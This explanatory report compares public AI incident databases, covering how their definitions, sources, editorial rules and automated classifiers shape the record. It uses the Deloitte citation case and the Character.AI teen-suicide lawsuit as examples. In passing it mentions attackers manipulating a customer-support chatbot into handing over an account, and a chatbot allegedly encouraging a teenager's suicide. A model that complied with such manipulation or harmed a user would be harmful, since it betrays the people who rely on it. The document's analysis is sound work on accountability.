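# AI incident databases: who compiles them and how their incentives shape the record

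## What an AI incident record is and who keeps the main ones

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system played some part in a harm. The events range from a driverless car hitting a pedestrian to a lawyer filing a brief that cites court cases that do not exist. The compilers include a non-profit with volunteer roots, the OECD (the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a university project, an independent public-interest project and companies with a commercial interest. Most of them learn of events from the news. Other publications use their figures. For example, numbers from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have appeared in the *2026 World Disasters Report* and in *Time* magazine, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

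### The parts of an entry

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report on welfare compliance for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for A$439,000 (about US$290,000). Academics then reported that it cited nonexistent works and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and issued a corrected version. It also agreed to refund part of the fee, Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

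The AI Incident Database (AIID) records this affair as *Incident 1193*. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, produces the database. Each record consists of an entry and a set of reports, the database's term for source documents. The entry has a title, a date, a paragraph of description and lists of the parties. The reports on this incident are two articles from the *Australian Financial Review*, one each from the *Guardian* and the *Financial Express*, and a post from the blog Pivot to AI. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a report keeps its source's headline and wording, while the editors write the entry themselves.

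Incident 1193, whose title ends "Contains Alleged AI-Generated Citations and Fabricated Legal Quote", is dated 22 August 2025. Editors try to date an entry by the day the event happened. They use the date of a lawsuit or first press report only when they cannot establish that day.

The entry then lists the parties, all described as "alleged". The developer is whoever built or supplied the AI system, and the editors give the class "large language model developers" instead of naming a company. The deployer, meaning whoever used or operated the system, is Deloitte. The ten harmed parties include the department, the Australian general public, three named scholars, "epistemic integrity" and Deloitte itself. The AI Incident Database's *Deloitte* page therefore lists this event twice, once with the firm as deployer and once as a harmed party. Further down the entry, a machine classifier labels the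 incident as false or misleading information, unintentional, and occurring after deployment.

The entry also has a "Responded" tag. In AIID usage, a response is a concrete action that someone takes because of an incident, such as Deloitte's refund, an investigation or a lawsuit. The entry has a box for variants too, which are separate events with the same AI system and much the same causes and harms as a known incident. Readers may submit a variant even if no outlet has covered it. The editors gave a separate entry to a similar case involving Deloitte in Canada, where a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador contained apparently non-existent citations. The likely reason is a rule in their guide that editors should link two events as related, rather than call one a variant, when the system behind either is unknown.

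The OECD has its own record of the Australian affair in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) attributes the errors to "hallucinations from OpenAI's GPT-4o", meaning the plausible inventions that language models sometimes produce. The summary, which a language model wrote, does not use the word "alleged".

### Incidents, issues and hazards

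Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system is "implicated" and someone alleges that people, property or the environment came to harm or narrowly escaped it. They apply a but-for test, which excludes an event if that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause. It need not have malfunctioned either, since scammers can use a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly.

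An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. An issue, the category below an incident, is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack would be an issue, and so, usually, would a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on.

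The OECD settled its terms in May 2024, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets them out. There, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
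- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

The two definitions differ in two ways. The AIID accepts an allegation of harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires that harm occurred. A near miss is also an incident under the AIID's rules, but looks more like a hazard under the OECD's wording. The OECD's software does not always apply the wording that way. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case in which a romance scammer had used AI-generated photographs to seek money from an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. The classifier filed it as an incident, even though bank staff and police stepped in before he lost anything.

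AIM also applies the term "hazard" broadly. In the same week, its hazards included a speech about catastrophic AI risks by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a decision by the cryptocurrency company Binance to fund defences against future code-breaking. Atherton and McGregor's guide sets a presumption against admitting forecasts and speculative scenarios as incidents.

### The aviation model

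The idea came from older industries. The AI Incident Database's mission statement cites "similar databases in aviation and computer security". Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who created the database, complained in 2020 that the field had no "collective memory of failing". *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) quotes that phrase in its review of four such databases.

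Aviation's incident records depend on people reporting their own mistakes. A pilot who misheard a clearance, or a mechanic who skipped a step, files an account of the mistake, often when nobody was hurt. Analysts look for the same mistake in other accounts, and the remedy (a new checklist, a redesigned switch) goes out to everyone who might repeat it. Few people would file if they could lose their licence for it, so the rules protect them from punishment for honest errors, though not for recklessness. People in aviation call this "just culture". The *Aviation Safety Reporting and Investigation Guidebook* from DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, devotes a section to why it matters. Its next section explains how a safety event differs from a safety issue, a distinction much like the AIID's between an incident and an issue.

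The case for extending incident reporting to AI rests on the limits of testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. Audits before release may not catch all of them, in part because a model can show unexpected capabilities once it is in use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power.

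The AI databases adopted the aim but few of the methods. Outsiders assemble most entries from press coverage and name the developer and the deployer where they can, whereas confidential aviation schemes remove names. The AI Incident Database's *About* page also mentions the US Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which may be a closer parallel. Officials compile FARS from police and other files, so it includes fatal road crashes whether or not the people involved choose to report them. But FARS aims to be a complete count, and no general AI database comes near that.

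### The compilers

McGregor began the AIID with funding from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of companies, universities, media and civil society groups, and opened it to the public in November 2020. He is now its executive director. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, does most of the day-to-day work on the record. The *About* page credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. Rodrigues and colleagues counted 583 incidents in November 2023. By late November 2026 the numbering had reached 1836, an entry on the AIID's *Large language model developers* page. The number of live entries may be somewhat lower, since editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers. The database is growing quickly for such a small staff. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026 alone.

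AIM entered its first phase in 2023. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, it starts from press reports because many other incidents never become public, and the reported cases are probably a small subset of the whole. Selection is automated. A news platform called Event Registry supplies clusters of articles that mention AI, and language models sort each cluster into incident, hazard or unrelated. In early December 2026 AIM held about 19,660 incidents and hazards together. That is more than ten times as high as the AIID's numbering goes, but the total includes speeches and warnings as well as injuries, so the OECD's subtitle for AIM, "Automated media discourse monitor", is a fair description.

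The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has been public longer than either. Charlie Pownall, its managing editor, founded it in June 2019 to understand the reputational and other risks of AI, and maintains it from the United Kingdom with a group of contributors. It has the widest scope of the general collections, with separate classes for incidents, issues, systems, and for datasets that have proved inaccurate, biased or intrusive. An event is added only if a trusted mainstream outlet, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, has covered it and Pownall then approves it. In November 2023 the repository had almost 1,200 entries, based on more than 8,100 reports, while the AIID had 798 incidents and issues combined.

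The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AIID's reports and adds no events of its own. It uses a language-model classifier that a company, Arcola AI, built and operates. By November 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 incidents. The labels for each incident include a severity rating, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. For severity that is a weak standard, because two reviewers who read the same ten incidents in the project's pilot agreed at only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the project plans a larger study.

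Specialist lists, such as the Political Deepfakes Database, try to record every case of one kind of failure. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the business school HEC Paris, keeps another, of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated material, typically fake citations. He also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* put his list at more than 1,300 cases in April 2026, 800 of them in American courts. By 4 June it had reached 1,545, according to TinyApps' blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), which also notes that Charlotin offers a citation checker with paid plans. The AIID, which covers AI harms of every kind, had numbered its incidents up to roughly the same figure in June.

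Companies also publish tallies. Digital Applied's *AI Incidents H1 2026 Retrospective* (2026) reports "fifty-plus" public incidents in the first half of the year and ranks their root causes, although it is dated 15 May, six weeks before the half-year ended. It appears under a banner advertising the firm's website audits.

Government registers are the last kind, and the only one to which someone is legally required to report. In 2021 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Such duties cover particular sectors or kinds of harm. At a workshop held by NIST, the American standards institute, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) was still proposing a mandatory, federally overseen repository for AI in general. It argued that the repository would bring in first-hand, validated reports.

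Collections that draw on news reports cannot offer first-hand, validated accounts. Atherton and McGregor's guide states that the AIID "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and the OECD says it does not independently verify what AIM contains. AIID editors do check that at least one source supports the event, the AI system's role and the harm, but this does not establish whether the source was right.

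| Compiler | Kind of organisation | Main source | Who decides on inclusion | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Non-profit | News articles, court filings and other public documents, from editors and public submissions | Human editors | Editors compare the entry with its sources but do not investigate the event |
| AIM | Intergovernmental body (OECD) | News articles, through Event Registry | Language models applying the OECD's definitions | None; the OECD disclaims verification |
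| AIAAIC | Independent public-interest project | Mainstream media coverage | Managing editor | Relies on the standing of the outlet |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | University project, with Arcola AI | AIID reports | The AIID's editors, in effect | Spot-checks of the labels, not of the events |
| Charlotin's court list | Individual scholar | Court decisions | Charlotin | Relies on the court, with some unconfirmed cases |
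| Company tallies, such as Digital Applied's | Commercial firm | Public incident reports | The firm | Up to the firm |
| Government registers | Regulator | Filings that the law requires | The legal threshold, as the filing company reads it | The regulator can question the company |

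## How an event becomes an entry

A newspaper article about a chatbot or a driverless car can enter the AIID because an editor read it, and AIM because a chain of language models processed it. The two methods often give different results, even for how many events took place.

### The AIID's editors

Anyone can propose an event to the AIID by filling in a form with a link to a source and the source's title, author, date and full text. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts 96 named submitters and more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains. For the original collection, according to the database's account of its history, a research assistant drew keywords from links that two earlier collectors had gathered, ran Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages.

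An editor first files the source as a report, then creates or updates the entry it supports. Atherton and McGregor treat this filing as preservation. The editor removes advertising and menus, and must compare anything an automatic tool fetched with the original page.

The editor then searches for duplicates by looking through existing summaries and the pages for the companies involved, and by trying alternate spellings, place names, case names and distinctive phrases from the source. If the editor still can't tell whether the event is new, they should keep the report and ask for a review.

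A new event then has to pass five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events? A trend or a general criticism is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but the source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Is there harm, or credible near harm, to some person, institution or interest that the editor can name?
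5. Is the evidence adequate? A single source will do if it supports the essentials.

The causation question uses the but-for test. If a company's AI programme held employees' data and the data leaked through ordinary access controls, the AIID would leave the leak out, because AI was the purpose of the programme but played no part in the leak. But a system can pass the test because of something it failed to detect or authority that someone gave it. For example, an incident in which attackers manipulate a customer-support chatbot into handing over an account would count.

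The test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. A hurried lawyer, for example, might have filed a poor brief anyway, though probably not one with invented cases. Paeth and colleagues accept that this cannot be determined for some incidents, so editors rely on what would probably have happened.

An event can count as an incident even if the harm is fairly minor, such as a court filing that someone later corrects or an unjustified account suspension. Inconvenience alone does not qualify, however widespread, so thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not make an incident unless the outage did further damage, such as interrupting emergency care.

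A legal citation made up by an AI model becomes an incident when it reaches a court or a client who relies on it, but usually not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. The AIID's legal entries therefore record failures of human checking as well as software errors, and a rise in their number could come from either.

After the AI Incident Database opened its list of issues, it explained that whether an event is classed as an incident or an issue depends mostly on whether someone alleges that it meets the stricter criteria for incidents. Plaintiffs, reporters and campaigners therefore have considerable influence over the decision, and the editors have nothing to file if nobody attributes a harm to AI.

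Editors follow an order of preference when choosing the source that first establishes an entry. They prefer public documents that directly establish the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure. Independent journalism with clear sourcing comes next, then specialist or local outlets with facts that nobody else has. A first-hand social media post is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Between sources of similar quality, editors take the earliest one that is free to read. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge a weakness in this ranking, which is that an institution's own document is good evidence of what the institution did or said but may be written to protect the institution from blame. They think the strongest records combine such documents with journalism.

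Later sources go into the existing entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident, or a response to it. The same goes for a lawsuit, a recall or an apology. Each incident therefore counts once, however many articles cover it.

The editors deliberately make an exception for campaigns. A disinformation operation and one of its deepfakes can each have an entry, and the same article may support both. The editors link the two entries, and they are not supposed to create one for every post or image. Still, anyone who adds up entries will count some events twice.

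Finally, the editor writes a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, hedging any claim that is still an allegation. If reporting after publication undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example because a forensic report turns out to be forged, editors should revise the entry and may have to reclassify or remove it. Editors may depart from any of these rules when applying it strictly would make the record less accurate or less fair.

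### Events without clear edges

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents to find those that were hard to fit to the database's rules. Several of the researchers run or edit the database, so they know its difficulties firsthand but are also reviewing their own work. They selected illustrative cases and grouped them by theme, but did not count how many incidents had each problem.

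An incident's start and end can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process. The end is also unclear, because children went into foster care and families fell into severe financial difficulty, and such harm goes on for years. The AIID has a single entry for the scandal, Incident 101. It could have treated each family as a separate incident, and the paper describes a tension between the two approaches without resolving it.

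Repeated incidents cause a similar problem. Crash reports involving the same car model often lack the technical detail to tell one crash from another, and investigators may group them. One AIID entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The problem is worse with chatbots, because even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when millions use the system. The AIID's category of variants was meant for such repetition, but someone still has to notice and record each variant.

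Some harms appear only in the aggregate. Incident 348 concerns an allegation that YouTube's recommendations pushed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, but a more polarised electorate may harm society. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include such cases. But under the 2026 guide, editors should file a case as an issue if the source gives only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events behind it. An event like Incident 348 might still qualify today as a "bounded deployment", but the editor would have to argue for it.

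The last difficulty is missing information. Companies hold some facts that editors cannot get, such as how a model was configured. Other facts are lost because nobody kept the logs or somebody destroyed them. A law requiring companies to report could help with the facts they hold, but it cannot recover lost ones.

Uncertainty also affects the labels that researchers add afterwards. Annotators had applied a harm taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to 214 incidents. They still disagreed after several rounds of clearer definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experience differed. Intangible harms were especially hard to label because annotators often could not tell whether the harm had happened or only could have. Another taxonomy, which covers the technical causes of failures in 188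 incidents, makes such uncertainty more explicit by marking each cause as known or potential. The AIID's own entries had no such marking in 2024. Editors can now explain a doubt in a note, although under the guide they should do so sparingly.

### AIAAIC's submissions and criteria

AIAAIC also takes proposals from the public. Submitters use its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form to give their real name and email address, briefly describe the event and state when it happened or escalated. Reviewers then check the proposal against criteria in a separate user guide.

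The form lists cases of "particular interest", including events with demonstrable harm and events in which real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy or backlash. It has nothing like the AIID's five questions. A public row that secrecy helped cause may therefore be included even if nobody can show harm. The AIID would probably file such a row as an issue or leave it out.

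AIAAIC promises to treat all submissions in strict confidence. This protects people who report on their own employer, but it also means that AIAAIC does not publish the submissions, so outsiders cannot compare what people propose with what the reviewers accept. AIAAIC has also restricted access to some of its data. According to an older description of the repository, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, readers could filter a public spreadsheet by location, industry, technology and type of transparency, but only "Premium Members" could see the data on impacts.

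### The OECD's chain of models

AIM starts with far more material. Event Registry handles over 150,000 news articles a day and tags each cluster of articles, which it calls an event, with concepts. AIM retrieves about 1,000 events a day with tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". The OECD's methodology page describes the later steps.

A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes the summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. OpenAI's models therefore classify events that involve OpenAI. The same two models then process the text of the individual articles. If the articles suggest a different label from the summary, the event takes the most common label among them. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes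 a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. If no article qualifies as either, the event is discarded.

The vote is a sensible check on a bad summary, but it gives every article equal weight. An AIID editor is supposed to prefer a court filing to a rewritten news story, but AIM never counts the filing because its input is news. The OECD describes no discount for reprints, so a wire story that twenty outlets carry might get twenty votes.

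Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then writes the title and summary and fills in the country, the type of harm, the severity and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country so that large English-language publishers do not dominate. The model does this once, when the item is added to the database. The published method includes no step for updating AIM's summary if a newspaper later corrects its story.

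Before a new item appears, AIM turns its summary into a list of numbers (an embedding) and finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar embeddings. It then uses the model o3-mini to check whether the new item belongs with any of them. If none fits, AIM creates a new incident or hazard entry.

AIM runs this process daily on events that are one to four days old. Over those four days it adds further articles to each event, which catches the peak of media coverage. Articles that appear later are, in the OECD's words, "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This seriously limits AIM as a record of harm, because lawsuits, regulators' findings and court judgments nearly always come more than four days after the event. AIM may record each of these as a new incident, whereas under the AIID's rules they would join the original entry.

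Grouping goes wrong inside the window as well. On 4 December 2026 the OECD's public list had two hazards for a single fall in the price of Bitcoin set off by investors' fears about AI and code-breaking. One has "Economic/Property" as its type of harm, and the other has none. The next day's list had the opposite error, a single hazard that combined a Samsung robot due for launch at a trade show, Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots and a Chinese arms maker's plans for military robots.

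In another item, from late November, the summary describes warnings by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the model's explanation of its label discusses a proposed global safety standard. The same OECD list puts a London protest against advanced AI under the "Real estate" industry. Anyone can find these items by reading a few days' entries, but a handful of examples can't establish an error rate, and the OECD's methodology page doesn't give one for its current models.

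The page may also be out of date. It describes three categories, but the model's explanations on the live list refer to at least two more, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". It also gives two figures for AIM's daily intake: "around 10" incidents or hazards in the summary table, and an average of 30 in a note just below it. Both figures were already there in September 2025.

AIM's growth suggests that the lower figure was about right for 2025 and the higher one is about right now, though this does not explain why both were on the page in 2025. In 2025 AIM was adding roughly 330 items a month, or 11 a day, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's list held about 18,712 items when the newest was from 31 October 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of about 27 a day. Some of the recent growth may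 come from older material, because the OECD is re-annotating items from before November 2024 with its newer method. Even so, anyone who quotes the lower figure today probably understates AIM's intake by more than half.

AIM also accepts events that the AIID's editors would probably reject. In early December its incidents included an estimate of what AI-enabled fraud costs the Brazilian economy each year and a report that AI-written phishing emails were increasing in Hungary. Both concern real harm, but neither is a bounded event, which the AIID requires. Another incident was an accusation that senior US Commerce Department officials obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The officials deny it. The model classified the chips as AI systems, but the accusation would probably fail the AIID's but-for test because AI is only the industry in which the alleged obstruction took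 place.

### Labour harms in two databases

For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025), Ledford searched both databases on 1 August 2024 for harms to workers. AIM returned 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports attached, while Ledford could assemble only 57 incidents from the AIID. The two searches differed in almost every respect, so these counts don't show that the AIID misses nine out of ten labour harms.

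| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-related incidents | 600 | 57 |
| News reports attached to them | 6,744 | 533 |
| Countries | United States only | All |
| Period | January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | All entries up to 1 August 2024 |
| Who applied the label | Software | Ledford, by hand, after a keyword search |
| Harms that had not yet happened | Included, 35% of the total | Excluded |

Two of these differences should have raised the AIID's count relative to AIM's. The AIID's 57 incidents come from all 721 then in the database, from any year or country, while AIM's 600 come from one country over 19 months. If both counts covered the same country and period, the gap would presumably be wider.

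The other differences have the opposite effect, and the treatment of future harms is the easiest to measure. AIM marked 35% of its worker incidents as a "future threat", compared with 25% across the database. Removing those worker incidents leaves about 390, still almost seven times the AIID's figure.

AIM's label was also very broad, covering both people whose jobs AI might change or replace and AI company staff under pressure to build the systems. Entertainment featured heavily, with many incidents about copyright and personal likeness. The Hollywood strikes, whose demands included controls on AI, received heavy news coverage, and Ledford points out that such coverage need not match an industry's actual exposure to harm.

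The label came from AIM's older software, which was not very accurate and was replaced by large language models in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a smaller model that looked for a sentence reporting an AI incident, then inferred who had been harmed from that sentence and the next two. In tests, 69% of the harmed groups it assigned were correct, and it found 66% of those it should have found.

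These two rates are close, so if workers were a typical group, wrong labels and missing labels would roughly cancel out in a total. The figure of 600 could then be about the right number of incidents that fit AIM's definition, even though perhaps three in ten of those counted did not fit it.

The model also made errors at an earlier step, when it decided what counted as an AI incident. It scored 89% for precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and 90% for recall (the share of real incidents that it found). But 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, a far higher proportion than in the daily news. The scores imply that the model wrongly accepted about 27 of the other 94. Event Registry had chosen those negative examples to resemble incidents, so the model would have wrongly accepted a smaller share of ordinary news, but there is vastly more ordinary news.

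Ledford's method for the AIID was much stricter. The database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of its reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing", "workplace" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents, which Ledford cut to 57 after reading the reports. Ledford excluded algorithms that administer unemployment benefits, most deepfakes, and AI companies' internal staffing disputes. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, partly because the word also appears in reports of consumer settlements. The search could not find incidents whose reports used none of the seven terms.

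What the articles emphasised also affected the count. An AIID incident can have many reports, and often most of them treated labour as a secondary topic. Ledford counted an incident if at least one report in the search results showed how AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work. Another researcher could reasonably have counted 40 incidents, or 80.

The ratio of about ten to one therefore cannot be used to estimate what the AIID misses. It combines a real difference in intake (AIM processes far more news) with differences in definition and search method, and the study provides no way to separate them. To do that, one person would have to apply one definition to a sample of American incidents from the same months in both databases. Ledford instead examined whether a policymaker could use either database to understand AI's risks to workers, and concluded that they could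 not, because both databases lacked enough vocabulary for labour and depended on how the press had framed each story.

AIM's newer models still apply the label "Workers" broadly. In late November and early December 2026, they gave it to a forecast about office jobs in France, Bill Gates's warning to the US Congress about AI and employment, and a dispute in Vietnam over dress designs that a fabric seller had allegedly copied with ChatGPT. Only the Vietnamese dispute looks like an incident under the AIID's rules.

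## How allegations are worded and how the caution gets lost

When an event enters a database, often only one side's account of it exists. A family blames a chatbot for a death, or a lawyer accuses an opponent of filing text that an AI model made up. The compiler then has to decide how much of the account to state as fact.

### From allegation to finding

Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors a wording rule for each stage that a claim may reach:

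| What has happened so far | How an editor should word it |
|---|---|
| Someone has made an allegation or filed a lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | State the admitted event directly, and keep hedging the cause or the harm if the company contests it |
| The parties settle without an admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged |
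| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding directly, and name the body where that is useful |

A settlement without an admission doesn't show whether the claim was true, because the defendant may have paid only to avoid a more expensive trial. A finding is much stronger evidence, but only of what the court or regulator decided. For example, a court may rule that a brief contains invented cases without deciding where they came from.

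Most entries make three separate claims: that harm happened, that an AI system was involved, and that the system helped cause the harm. One claim can be confirmed while another is still only alleged. For example, Deloitte admitted to some use of generative AI in its Australian report, but that doesn't establish that the AI invented the false citations, so the word "Alleged" in the AIID's title for the incident is still defensible. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated", the term in the AIID's definition of an incident, does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

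These distinctions exist only in the wording. Editors fill in fields for the date, the parties and the systems, but no field records what stage a claim has reached. A researcher who downloads the data can't filter for incidents with an official finding, and would have to read the reports attached to each entry to find them.

AIM has no comparable rules for wording. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but AIM's software can establish only that news articles describe harm. The OECD's disclaimers attribute any views on AIM to the news outlets, even though the OECD's own language models write the labels, summaries and explanations. Each entry also carries a notice against reporting its contents as the OECD's official view. So when a model writes that a chatbot caused a death, neither the newspaper nor the OECD has endorsed that wording.

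### One lawsuit in two databases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Since April 2023 he had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and had spent much of that time with one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a harmful dependency and encouraged him to take his own life.

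The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The deal also covered other families' lawsuits, and at that point the companies had agreed only "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Unless someone reopened Garcia's case, no court will decide what part the chatbot played.

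Nobody disputes the death. The company accepted that the boy had used its product when it mourned "the tragic loss of one of our users" in a statement on 23 October 2024, preserved in a VentureBeat article held by the AI Incident Database (2024). Only the third claim, that the chatbot helped to cause the death, remains an allegation.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* separates these claims fairly well. Its title is "Character.ai Chatbot Allegedly Influenced Teen User Toward Suicide Amid Claims of Missing Guardrails". The description states the death as fact, then uses "reportedly" for the boy's dependence on the chatbot and "allegedly" for its effect on his mental health. It attributes the complaint about missing safeguards to the lawsuit. The editors list Character.ai and its founders as alleged developers but leave out Google, which Garcia also sued.

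The entry contains the legal complaint and 37 news articles, and 35 of these 38 reports date from 2024. Two cover the settlement, including The New York Times' *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death* (2026). The editors added the settlement to a dated timeline in their notes and left "Allegedly" in the title, as the rule requires. Neither the timeline nor any of the 38 headlines mentions a May 2025 ruling that allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.

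At least five AIM entries cover the death or the lawsuit, and their language is far more certain. The model's explanation for its label in the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) is that a chatbot "directly contributed to severe harm". In the OECD's *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), from a month later, the explanation first describes the chatbot's use as "directly" leading to harm and, two sentences later, as "indirectly" causing it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) groups an article about Garcia with coverage of proposed laws.

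The May 2025 ruling led to the worst errors. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at such an early stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Letting the case proceed therefore doesn't confirm those claims. But in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), at least ten of the explanations attached to individual articles treat the ruling as confirmation. For a Reuters article, the model wrote that the decision "confirms the AI system's role in the harm".

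Some explanations in that entry present a claim first as an allegation and then as a fact. For an article in *Newsday*, the model wrote that the chatbot's use "is alleged to have directly led to harm", and two sentences later that it "has directly led to significant harm". Only the misread ruling comes between the two statements. The OECD's definition probably contributes to this, because it requires a causal link and has no option for an alleged one. A model that labels a death as an incident therefore has to write as though the link were established.

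At least ten of the entry's articles have the same headline, evidently because they reprint a single wire story. That story therefore appears to have counted ten times toward the label.

The entry's title doesn't match most of its contents either. The first article is an opinion piece of 1 May arguing that Congress should hold app stores accountable, and the summary at the top of the entry repeats the explanation for that piece word for word. Three weeks later, AIM added more than thirty articles about the ruling in the wrongful-death lawsuit, but the title and summary stayed the same, so these articles appear under a headline about app stores. The summary states as fact that the chatbot "encouraged suicidal thoughts", but neither it nor the entry's harm types mention the death.

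Summaries can also drop the quotation marks that show a word is an allegation. In October 2025, several French and Spanish newspapers put "manipulation" in quotation marks because it was the mother's accusation. The summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) simply calls the exchanges "romantic and manipulative". For one Arabic-language article in that entry, the model wrote that the family's accusation "establishes a direct or indirect causal link".

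AIM's software preserves hedges inconsistently. The summary in the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) describes parents as "alleging" that chatbots influenced their children, but the explanation immediately below it says the chatbots' interactions with children "have directly resulted in severe harm".

All these entries may still be correctly labeled incidents. The OECD's definition includes indirect causes, and months of conversation with a chatbot quite possibly contributed to the death. But the explanations go beyond what any court, regulator or company has said.

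| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Main entries on the case | One | At least five, dated November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Titles | "Allegedly Influenced" | "Linked to" in three of the five |
| Causal language | "Reportedly", "allegedly", "the lawsuit claims" | "Directly contributed", "directly led to harm" |
| Sources | The legal complaint and 37 articles | News articles only |
| After the settlement | The editors added a note and two articles | The November 2024 entry still didn't mention it in late November 2026 |

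"Linked to" is safer than "caused", but vague. It could mean only that the boy used the chatbot, which nobody disputes, or that the chatbot led to his death, which has not been established.

### Invented citations of unknown origin

In the Setzer case, the open question is what the AI system caused. When a legal citation is invented, anyone can check that the cited case does not exist, but it may be unclear whether an AI system was involved.

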